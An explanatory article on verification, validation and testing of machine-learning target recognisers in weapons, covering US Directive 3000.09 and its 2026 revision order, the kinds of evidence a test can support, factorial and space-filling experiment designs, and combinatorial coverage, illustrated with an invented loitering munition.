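# Verification, validation and accreditation methods for machine-learning components in weapons

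## What has to be shown about a learned component, and why ordinary software checks fall short

Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) are the checks and official decisions an armed force uses to establish that a weapon, or a tool for judging the weapon, is fit for its purpose. Verification checks that a thing meets its stated specification. Validation checks that the thing, or a model of it, is adequate for its intended real use. Accreditation is an official decision that a model, simulation or dataset is acceptable for a stated purpose. Armed forces developed these practices for hardware and for software that people write line by line. Some newer weapons contain a machine-learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from examples. An image recogniser in a missile's seeker, for instance, may have been trained on many thousands of labelled photographs. Inspectors can't read and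 check the rule it uses to tell a tank from a tractor, because no engineer wrote that rule down.

### The three terms in American usage

A component can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a recogniser may meet a specification that covers only daylight and paved roads, but be of little use to an army that expects to fight at dusk on farm tracks.

The US Department of Defense uses the three terms more narrowly. Its *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024) applies them to models, simulations and associated data. Verification concerns whether a simulation matches its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation concerns how accurately it represents the real world for its specific intended use. Accreditation is the "official certification" that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. Users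 have to state the class of problem, how they will apply the simulation and what sort of output they need, and the record has to identify the version and the authority that made the decision. So in the traditional scheme, an official accredits the simulator that generates test scenes for a seeker, while the seeker itself goes through test and evaluation before senior officials approve it for use.

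Simulation engineers use "model" to mean a representation of a system or process, such as the flight of a missile, while machine-learning engineers use it to mean the trained component itself. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, warns readers not to confuse the two. It also leaves a fuller treatment of VV&A for data and models to later editions, as the Department expands its policies in that area, which suggests that the Department was still developing its rules for accrediting learned components in early 2025.

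### Neural networks, their data and an invented munition

Most image recognisers are neural networks, and a neural network is a long calculation. The input is a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights of its own, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces any negative total with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

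max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights and b is a fixed offset. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with other weights, and so on to a last layer that gives a score for each possible answer. The highest score wins.

Programmers choose the number of layers and units in a network, and training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the usual method for recognisers, developers assemble images with correct labels (the training data) and start from random weights. A training program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The Department of Defense guidebook also describes unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, and reinforcement learning, in which a component makes a sequence of choices towards a goal in a changing and perhaps hostile environment.

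A good score on the training data proves little, because a network with enough weights can fit accidental patterns in that data. If every military truck in the photographs stood on snow, the network may have learned to detect snow. Developers therefore measure performance on test data not used in training. This is hardly enough for an official test, since developers who repeatedly see the test results will end up tuning the network to them. The two sets may also contain different frames from the same video, which are almost the same picture. Testers withhold an independent test set from the developers, and it shares no instance with the developers' data. Testers also need a test oracle, which decides whether an output is right. For a recogniser, the oracle is usually the label on the image, and people make mistakes when they label blurred aerial pictures.

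To compare the methods, we use an invented example of a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives on it. Its camera feeds an image recogniser. Under the specification, the recogniser must not mistake a civilian truck for a military vehicle in more than 1% of encounters. An encounter lasts as long as one truck stays continuously in view.

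The error rate depends on whether errors are counted per image or per encounter. Suppose the recogniser wrongly classifies one image in a thousand as military, a truck stays in view for a hundred images, and a single wrong classification counts as a declaration. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false declaration in one encounter would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Successive images look alike, so real errors cluster and the true figure would probably be lower, but an error rate of 0.1% per image does not establish a rate of 1% per encounter.

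The requirement also has to hold across the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For this munition, the envelope might cover heights from 200 to 1,000 metres, daylight and dusk, dry weather and rain, and open country and villages. A condition that testers vary, such as weather, is a factor, and each value it takes, such as rain, is a level. A scenario is a full test situation, with its environment, its actors and their movements over time. For example, a truck leaves a village at dusk, passes under trees and stops beside an armoured vehicle.

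One line of specification would not be enough, because a recogniser that labelled everything "civilian" would satisfy it. A real specification would also limit how many military vehicles the recogniser may miss.

### Why code-based checks fail

Engineers verify conventional safety-critical software, such as flight controls, by checking its code against written requirements. They break each requirement into smaller ones and trace each of those to the lines that implement it. They also trace each line back to a requirement and treat any line that serves none as suspect. They derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

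Suppose a fuze program contains the decision "arm if at least ten seconds have passed since launch and airspeed exceeds 50 metres per second". Branch coverage requires at least one test in which the program arms the fuze and one in which it does not. The strictest civil-aviation rules also require tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If the full set of tests never executes some branch, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

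These checks do not prove the program correct, but they are strong evidence, because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason that somebody can state and review, and because the program handles inputs that take the same path through the code in much the same way. A test at twelve seconds is therefore also evidence of how the program behaves at thirteen.

Neither reason holds for a neural network. Shrink the recogniser to a toy that takes two measurements of a vehicle, each on a scale from 0 to 1: engine heat h and length l. It computes

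score = 2.0h + 1.5l − 3.0

and declares "military" if the score is above zero. A civilian truck with h = 0.9 and l = 0.6 scores 1.8 + 0.9 − 3.0 = −0.3, and the toy correctly leaves it alone. Now let training settle on 2.5 for the first weight instead of 2.0. The same truck scores +0.15, and the toy declares it a military vehicle. The code is identical in the two versions. Both take the same two branches, and two tests would give either of them full branch coverage. The requirement about civilian trucks corresponds to no line that a reviewer could point to. It holds or fails according to a number in a data file.

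With two weights, an analyst could still work out which vehicles fall on the wrong side. The Department of Defense guidebook puts computer-vision models at up to hundreds of millions of parameters (weights and offsets). Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary statistical regression, these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem. Treating each unit's "replace negatives with zero" step as a branch would not make branch coverage an adequate check, because what the network does with an image depends on the combination of branches taken. Each test image sends every unit one way or the other, so a modest set of images might well send most units both ways. But a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 302 digits. Even though many of those patterns can never occur, no test programme will get through the rest.

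Repairs are also harder to verify. A programmer who corrects one branch of the fuze program can usually show which other parts the change affects and retest those. Developers who retrain a recogniser to fix its trouble with flatbed trucks, for example, may change every weight in it, so its earlier success with tankers may not carry over to the retrained version. The guidebook lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the difficulties of testing, along with sensitivity to small changes in input and the complex dependence of outputs on the training data. It concludes that testers lose much of their ability to generalise from particular tests. That seems right, because testers can run more cases but can no longer assume that the result of one holds for similar cases.

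The trouble comes from learned weights, so it does not apply to every program labelled "AI". The Department of Defense guidebook treats expert systems and other programs whose rules people wrote as "just software", to which standard methods apply. A learned component also sits inside ordinary code, which loads the weights, reads the camera and has to finish its arithmetic on time. Tracing and branch coverage remain the proper checks for that code. They can show that the munition carries out the calculation faithfully, but not whether the calculation gives good answers.

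### Three kinds of claim

If inspecting the code cannot show that the recogniser meets its requirement, other methods must do so, and not all of them support the same kind of conclusion.

A statistical claim sets an upper bound on a failure rate. Let D be the mix of encounters with civilian trucks that the munition will have in use, and let p be the share of those encounters in which the recogniser declares "military". The claim is that p ≤ 0.01, with some stated confidence because testers saw only a sample. The example requirement takes this form, which bounds only the average failure rate over D. Suppose that rain at dusk accounts for 2% of encounters and that the recogniser fails in half of those and nowhere else. Then p = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the recogniser meets the requirement even though it mistakes half the civilian trucks it encounters in rain at dusk for military ones. The claim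 also applies only to D. If the campaign moves to a rainier season and rain at dusk rises to 20% of encounters, p rises to 0.1 with the same weights.

A coverage claim is a claim that the tests included certain conditions, such as every listed combination of weather and light. It describes only the tests, so it would be true even if the recogniser had failed all of them. Coverage claims are useful for exposing gaps. If a coverage table has no entry for rain at dusk, the tester knows that a good average score is no evidence of performance in those conditions. Branch coverage of ordinary code is also a coverage claim, but it is stronger evidence only because the path an input takes through the code indicates how the code treats it, which is not the case in a neural network.

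A universal claim is a claim that no input in a given set produces a given output. If f(x) is the recogniser's answer to image x and S is a set of images, the claim is that f(x) ≠ "military" for every x in S. It involves no sampling or confidence level, and a single counterexample refutes it. A mathematician can define S as "all images that differ from this photograph of a truck by at most two brightness steps in any pixel" and may be able to prove something about all of them, but nobody can define the set of all possible pictures of civilian trucks. A universal claim about a recogniser therefore tends to cover only a small neighbourhood around an existing image, which will not include images of the next truck on the road.

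Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Proving that a recogniser withstands small alterations to a thousand photographs does not give its failure rate across a province. A recogniser with a failure rate of 0.3% may still give a wrong answer for some tiny alteration of nearly every photograph. An evaluator who reads that a recogniser "passed" has to find out which claim the test supported before deciding how much weight to give the result.

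### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and identify candidates or home in on the chosen target. The invented munition could be either, depending on whether it or an operator makes the final selection, and the testing duties are the same for both.

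Both kinds of weapon, whatever their acquisition route, must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software and realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing accompanies the design work, and operational testing tries the system under conditions like those of use. Together, this work must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It must also show that the weapon completes engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else breaks off or seeks further operator input, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already demanded this rigour in the same words.

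For weapons with AI capabilities, the 2023 text also requires testing to verify and validate that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. After initial operational testing, any change to the system requires new checks that critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools wherever feasible. The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in design or environment that require more testing. When a fix means retraining, rapid reprogramming conflicts with keeping safety features from degrading, for the reason given above.

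Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against incoming materiel. Before development, the officials check that there are adequate plans for verification and testing. Before fielding, they check that this work has assessed performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the general testing duties.

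The directive contains no failure rate, number of trials or preferred method. Its definition of "failure" covers jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly rules out achieving safety by never engaging, so a recogniser that labels everything civilian would not satisfy it. The directive leaves others to decide what level of risk to a truck driver is acceptable. The Department of Defense lists both new verification methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" among the research and development priorities that an under secretary oversees, so in 2023 it evidently considered both unfinished. Lower-level documents, including DoD Manual 5000.101, cover test practice.

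The clause about adaptive adversaries is the hardest to meet with the claims described above. A statistical claim assumes a particular mix of encounters, but an enemy who learns that the recogniser fails at dusk in wet weather will choose those conditions. Realistic testing can include only the countermeasures that testers think of. A universal claim would hold whatever the enemy did, but only within the set it covers.

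Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely programmes follow such policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The GAO measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is guidance and separate from Directive 3000.09. It also surveyed only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a concern, because the directive requires monitoring for weapons.

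### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a review every year. This puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS.

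The memorandum is mainly about speed of adoption, but it still requires agencies to apply testing, evaluation, validation and verification, among other measures. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardised methods for that work to the White House. The methods may be classified where necessary, so the public may never read all of them. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

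The White House memorandum defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary, "including outside intended operating conditions". This could widen what testers have to cover. The 2023 directive ties the robustness of AI to design requirements, and its principle of reliability calls for testing within defined uses. If the invented munition's envelope leaves out snow, a tester following the 2023 directive has no obvious duty to test it in snow. Under the memorandum's definition, the tester would need some evidence of how it performs in snow, smoke, sandstorms and any number of other conditions. It is unclear whether the revised directive adopts this wording.

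The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no report that the new directive had been issued or that the deadline had been missed. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The January 2023 text remains the latest version whose wording is certain.

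## Designed experiments: choosing test conditions to measure what affects performance

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing but leaves testers to choose the conditions. If they flew the munition in whatever weather turned up, they would learn its average score but little about what affected it. If most of the rainy flights took place at dusk, for example, nobody could tell whether rain or poor light had hurt the recogniser. In a designed experiment, testers vary the conditions in a planned pattern that lets them separate such effects. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the method in the 1920s for crop trials. According to Medlin, Avery and Miller (2021), in *Test Design Challenges in Defense Testing*, the American defence community has widely adopted the classical designs for live tests. The three work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the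 Pentagon.

### Setting up the test

Testers first choose a response, the quantity they will measure. The choice can change which conditions look difficult. *AVOIDDS* (2023), a set of simulated images for training vision systems to spot other aircraft, includes results for a baseline detector in different kinds of cloud. In stratus, 99.9% of its detections were real aircraft, against 99.1% in clear sky, so stratus looks marginally easier by that measure. But the detector found only 84.6% of the aircraft in stratus, against 90.5% in clear sky.

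For the invented munition, the response is whether the recogniser correctly labels a military vehicle in one encounter. The testers pick three factors with two levels each: weather (dry or rain), light (daylight or dusk) and setting (open country or village). A full factorial design includes every combination, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With 50 encounters per combination, the test needs 400 encounters.

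They then put the trials in random order. Otherwise, dirt building up on the lens might coincide with the rainy trials and look like an effect of rain. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a report led by Virginia Tech for the Pentagon's operational test office, lists two further precautions. Replication means repeating a combination to see how much results vary by chance. Blocking means grouping similar trials, such as those flown on the same day, so that differences between groups do not obscure the effects of interest.

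Testers cannot randomise the weather, however. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells planners to allow for limits on randomisation and on control of the factors. These limits can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose one storm supplies 50 rainy encounters, and encounters in the same storm have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating the effect of rain, they are worth only about 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or 14, independent encounters. Several short sessions in different storms would be better than one long session.

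### How many trials

The number of trials depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the testers want to notice if a condition lowers correct recognition from 90% to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the power). The usual approximation for each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196,

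or about 200 encounters. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Testers who change one factor at a time need a baseline condition (dry, daylight, open country) and three others that each differ from it in one factor. At 200 encounters per condition, that takes 800 encounters. The factorial design needs only 400, because every encounter counts in all three comparisons. Half take place in rain and half in dry weather, and the same 400 also split evenly by light and by setting.

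This saving assumes that the encounters are independent and that the fall from 90% to 80% is the average across the levels of the other factors. The 5% applies to each factor separately, so with three factors the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The 400 encounters are enough only for average effects. To find out whether rain does more harm at dusk than in daylight, analysts compare four groups of 100, which doubles the statistical error. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects with the same power would take about 1,600 encounters.

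Rare errors require even more encounters to study. If the response variable were whether the system falsely declared a civilian truck to be a target, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 encounters per condition.

### Reading the results

Suppose the 400 encounters give the following results, with 100 encounters in each cell and no difference between villages and open country.

| Correct recognitions per 100 | Daylight | Dusk |
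|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90 | 88 |
| Rain | 88 | 50 |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factors. Here the recogniser averages 89% in dry weather and 69% in rain, so the main effect of rain is a drop of 20 points. That average is misleading, because the drop is 2 points in daylight and 38 at dusk. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, statisticians call it an interaction.

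Because each answer is either right or wrong, analysts usually fit a logistic regression. They model the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line through the percentages could go past 100%. With R = 1 for rain, D = 1 for dusk and both otherwise zero, the fit is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.20 − 0.20R − 0.20D − 1.79RD,

where p is the probability of correct recognition. For rain at dusk the right-hand side is about zero, which gives p = 50%. Without the last term it would be 1.80, and the model would predict 86%. The interaction coefficient is about three times its standard error of 0.58, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

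Testers who changed one factor at a time would have flown 800 encounters, found rates between 88% and 90%, and never tested rain and dusk together. Real tests can have the same limitation. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes a drone test that covered height thoroughly, with seven heights from 30 to 121 metres. But the footage came from one car park in Virginia, early on a 2 °C morning. Those conditions minimised thermal crossover, the loss of contrast when vehicles and background reach similar temperatures, so the results show little about how height and temperature together affect detection.

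*Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a US Air Force thesis, compared factorial designs with changing one factor at a time, which was then the practice for testing American target recognisers. Higdon simulated test results for two recognition algorithms under conditions that included camouflage and revetments (protective earth walls). Factorial testing with logistic regression gave more accurate and efficient evaluations. However, the comparison favoured this method because Higdon generated the data from a logistic formula, which a real recogniser may not follow.

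The table also lets analysts estimate performance for different mixes of encounters without new flights, provided that the rate in each cell still holds. Its plain average is 79% because a quarter of the trials took place in rain at dusk. If the munition will meet 70% of its targets in dry daylight, 18% in dry dusk, 10% in rainy daylight and 2% in rain at dusk, the expected rate is about 89%. If rain at dusk rises to 20% of encounters and the other conditions keep their relative proportions, the expected rate falls to about 82%.

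### Testing only some of the combinations

Ten factors have 1,024 combinations at two levels each and 59,049 at three levels each. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. For the munition, one half-fraction consists of dry daylight in a village, dry dusk in open country, rainy daylight in open country, and rainy dusk in a village. Each level of each factor appears twice.

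With the rates in the table, the recogniser would average 70% in villages (90% and 50%) and 88% in open country. Villages would seem to lower the rate by 18 points, although they make no difference, because the only test in rain at dusk took place in a village. Under this design, testers cannot distinguish the effect of villages from the interaction between weather and light, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Engineers accept aliasing when they have reason to think interactions are small, but that assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, whose output depends on many inputs in combination. The Department of Defense (2025) cautions in its modelling and simulation guidebook that the choice of design determines what information testers can gather.

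Sometimes a standard fractional factorial design is impossible, perhaps because a test range bans low flights at dusk. A computer can then search for an optimal design, the set of permitted trials that best suits a stated model. A D-optimal design minimises the joint uncertainty about the model's coefficients. In logistic regression, the information from one trial is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the recogniser is right. This is 0.25 when the recogniser is right half the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time. Testers therefore need rough estimates of the coefficients before they can choose the best trials. Freeman and colleagues met a similar difficulty with failure counts for repairable equipment, and were investigating Bayesian designs, which start from a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single guess.

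### Complications with learned components

Height varies continuously, and tests at only two heights don't measure performance between them. Suppose the recogniser fails between 550 and 650 metres, where vehicles appear at a size that was rare in its training data. Tests at 200 and 1,000 metres would miss the failure, and a logistic regression with a single height term couldn't represent it, because its predictions can only rise or fall steadily across the range. In *TDBench* (2025), a study of general-purpose vision-language models on overhead images, accuracy in simulated scenes generally declined as height increased from 5 to 150 metres, but it peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 for cars and 15 for trucks and buses. These results show a curve that tests at two heights would miss and an interaction between height and vehicle type, though not an abrupt failure.

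Space-filling designs deal with this by spreading runs through the whole range. In a Latin hypercube, a common type, testers with 20 runs divide the range of each factor into 20 slices and place exactly one run in each slice. For heights from 200 to 1,000 metres, each slice is 40 metres deep, so any band of failure at least 80 metres deep gets at least one run because it contains a whole slice. The runs may miss a thinner band, or one that appears only in rain at dusk. Analysts then fit a flexible curve to the results instead of a straight line.

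Space-filling designs suit simulators better than flight tests, because a flight-test crew cannot set the rain to 20 different intensities. *Design choice and machine learning model performances* (2022), which compares several families of design, describes pure space-filling designs as impractical for physical experiments. Their test points also become sparse quickly as the number of factors grows. For simulations with many factors, the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook suggests dividing up the range of conditions, combining related variables or taking a larger sample.

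Testers cannot control many of the features that affect an image recogniser. A crew can set the height of a flight, but not the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) sorts existing test images by target size, background and attributes such as thermal crossover. This allows factors that nobody set to be studied, but those factors may occur together. If small targets mostly appear against cluttered backgrounds, comparing results by target size will partly measure the effect of clutter. Higdon recommended recording such features in detail and including them in the regression, which can help only with the features that were recorded.

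*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses synthetic images to pair scenes in bad weather with the same scenes in clear conditions, so that only the weather differs. On average, the drone detectors performed worse in every adverse condition, apparently because they missed more drones rather than raised more false alarms. The weather is simulated, though, and real rain may have effects that the simulation leaves out, such as drops on the lens.

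Autonomous weapons also complicate designed experiments because their own choices alter the conditions they meet. Suppose the munition descends whenever its recogniser has low confidence. Its images from low heights will then show the vehicles that are hardest to recognise, and flying low may appear in a regression to harm recognition even if it helps. Testers can avoid this by testing the recogniser separately on images from assigned heights. In tests of the whole munition, they would treat only the starting conditions as factors and height as one of the results. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) similarly concludes that factorial designs are probably best suited to lower-level components.

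### Testing in stages

Few teams have the resources to study every factor closely from the start. The autonomy guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which teams use early results to choose later trials. After the half-fraction above, for example, they could fly the other four combinations. In those, rain at dusk occurs only in open country, so villages would seem to help by 18 points. Averaging the two estimates of the village effect gives zero, and the combined data show the interaction between weather and light.

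Testing in stages also lets a team stop early, but the team needs to fix the stopping rule in advance. Analysts who check for a significant effect at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, have about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Freeman and colleagues applied Bayesian methods to published reliability data on Stryker armoured vehicles, updating their estimates as the test went on. They calculated how many miles of testing the programme could have saved for each variant by stopping once the evidence was sufficient. Stopping rules for a learned component would also have to allow for retraining, since a new version may have different error rates.

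### Published defence examples

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has to judge whether test plans are adequate. In a 2012 training course, it taught its action officers to use designed experiments when making that judgement, and to check a plan's breadth of coverage, power and confidence level. Most published military examples concern conventional equipment, such as Stryker vehicles. One example comes from the Pentagon's centre for scientific test and analysis techniques, hosted by the Air Force Institute of Technology. In *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, Cortes and Ahner re-examined a past test of a surface radar and compared the original evaluation of one objective with what a designed experiment could have provided. Their study illustrates the method but came too late to affect any decision about the radar.

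Work on learned components is newer and further from field testing. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) notes that AI researchers do not yet use designed experiments widely. In a 2023 report on testing AI and autonomous systems, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university group working for the Pentagon, listed a study of how to build test sets by experimental design. It also surveyed more than 200 papers on testing AI and found that they concentrate on developmental testing and give much less attention to the later stages, when armed forces test and use the whole system. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining data and models of different fidelity to plan efficient tests, with computer vision as its example. Public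 accounts that give both the design and the results for a learned recogniser in a fielded weapon are hard to find, and the military examples here are all American.

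## Combinatorial testing: covering the combinations of operating conditions

A designed experiment measures how much each condition changes performance. Combinatorial testing aims only to make every combination of a few conditions occur in at least one test, so that a failure that depends on such a combination has a chance to appear. Software engineers use it widely. Since about 2020, researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have adapted it to machine learning, with some funding from the US Army and DOT&E.

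### Most software failures involve few factors

Suppose the fuze program has an error in code that runs only when the battery is cold and the launch height is low. A test with only one of these conditions will not reveal the error, but any test with both will, whatever the other settings are. Testers who try every pair of values are therefore certain to trigger the failure at least once.

Richard Kuhn and other NIST researchers studied how many factors real software failures involve. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that interactions among six or fewer factors can trigger most of these failures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites a lower range of two to four factors for most faults. This makes sense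 for hand-written code, since programmers rarely write a decision that depends on seven conditions at once. However, these findings describe past programs and don't rule out a failure that requires seven factors.

### Covering arrays

The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of all valid combinations of values of t factors that appear in it. In symbols,

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data D, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "number of". A test set with 100% coverage is a covering array of strength t.

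Take the munition's three factors and write each test as three digits: weather (0 for dry, 1 for rain), light (0 for daylight, 1 for dusk) and setting (0 for village, 1 for open country). There are three pairs of factors with four pairs of values each, so 12 value pairs in all. Four tests cover them:

| Test | Weather and light | Weather and setting | Light and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
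| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Every pair of columns contains 00, 01, 10 and 11. Testing every full combination would take eight tests instead of four. These four tests are also the half-fraction described earlier. A covering array only ensures that conditions such as rain and dusk occur together in some test; it isn't designed to separate the effects of the factors. The 3-way coverage here is 4 out of 8, so a failure that needs rain, dusk and open country together (111) would go undetected.

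The saving grows with the number of factors. Six factors with three levels each have 3⁶ = 729 full combinations, but only 15 × 9 = 135 value pairs, and each test contains 15 of those pairs at once. Twelve tests are enough:

001010, 100001, 010100, 112112, 211211, 121121, 220022, 022202, 202220, 012021, 201102, 120210.

Anyone can check this by picking two positions and finding all nine pairs of digits there. The 12 tests cover at most 240 of the 540 possible triples. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that, for a fixed t and number of levels, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so adding factors requires few extra tests. Raising t requires many more. With three levels, covering all pairs takes at least 9 tests, all triples at least 27 and all six-way combinations at least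 729.

### Comparing training data with the place of use

For a learned component, the combinations of conditions in the training data matter as well as those in the tests. Analysts treat each image as a row, with its recorded weather, light and setting as the values, and compute coverage over the rows.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) extended this to a comparison of two datasets. Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that the other lacks:

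SDCCₜ(deployment, training) = |combinations in deployment but not in training| / |combinations in deployment|.

Suppose the munition's training images show dry daylight in open country, dry dusk in open country, and rainy daylight in villages. These conditions contain 8 of the 12 value pairs, or 67%. The army sends the munition to a region where it will meet dry daylight in open country and rainy dusk in villages. Those conditions contain six pairs, and the training set lacks two of them (rain with dusk, and dusk with villages), so the set difference is 2/6, or 33%. The set difference in the other direction is 4/8, or 50%, because four of the eight training pairs don't occur in the new region.

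The measure counts combinations without weighting them by how common they are. It would be 33% whether rainy dusk in villages made up 2% of the encounters or 90%.

### Aircraft in satellite images

Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with a recogniser that detects aircraft in satellite images. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides from an overlapping team, gives the details. The team trained the recogniser on about 22,000 images from Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. The 12 factors were the mean and variance of six colour measures, such as redness and brightness, and the team divided each factor into three bins. It then counted combinations of one factor's bin and the label (aircraft or no aircraft), of which 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 are possible.

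The southern images contained 60 of these combinations and the northern images 67. The southern set lacked eight of the northern combinations (12%), while the northern set lacked only one of the southern ones (2%). Accuracy followed the same pattern. The recogniser trained on southern images scored 93% on northern images, five points below the team's target, while the one trained on northern images showed no drop on southern ones. All eight combinations missing from the southern set involved aircraft, such as aircraft in dark images, so the comparison also indicated which pictures to collect. But the study compared only two regions, so the match between coverage and accuracy could be a coincidence.

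The team next added northern images to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97% with 157 images that contained missing five-way combinations, and to 95% with 157 random images. Part of this gap may arise because moving the 157 unusual images into the training set also removed them from the test set. If the recogniser would have misclassified all of them, removing them would by itself raise accuracy by about 1.5 points.

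### Rotated digits

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports a more controlled experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its region on a map made by an autoencoder. The autoencoder is a separate network that compresses images so that similar ones tend to lie close together.

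| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated pairs missing from upright set | Upright pairs missing from rotated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of deployment combinations missing from the training data, the natural measure for an army about to deploy a recogniser, did not track accuracy. It was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees of rotation, although accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75. Only the reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from the deployment data, rose steadily as accuracy fell. That correlation was absent in early trials without the autoencoder factor, because rotating a digit does not change its loops or the amount of ink.

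Coverage was better at picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs all occurred in training, but 18% of those with at least one new pair. Testers could use coverage to build a hard test set. None of the four factors recorded the angle, however, and the network often failed even on images with no new pairs. At 90 degrees, it got 79% of the 6,848 such images wrong.

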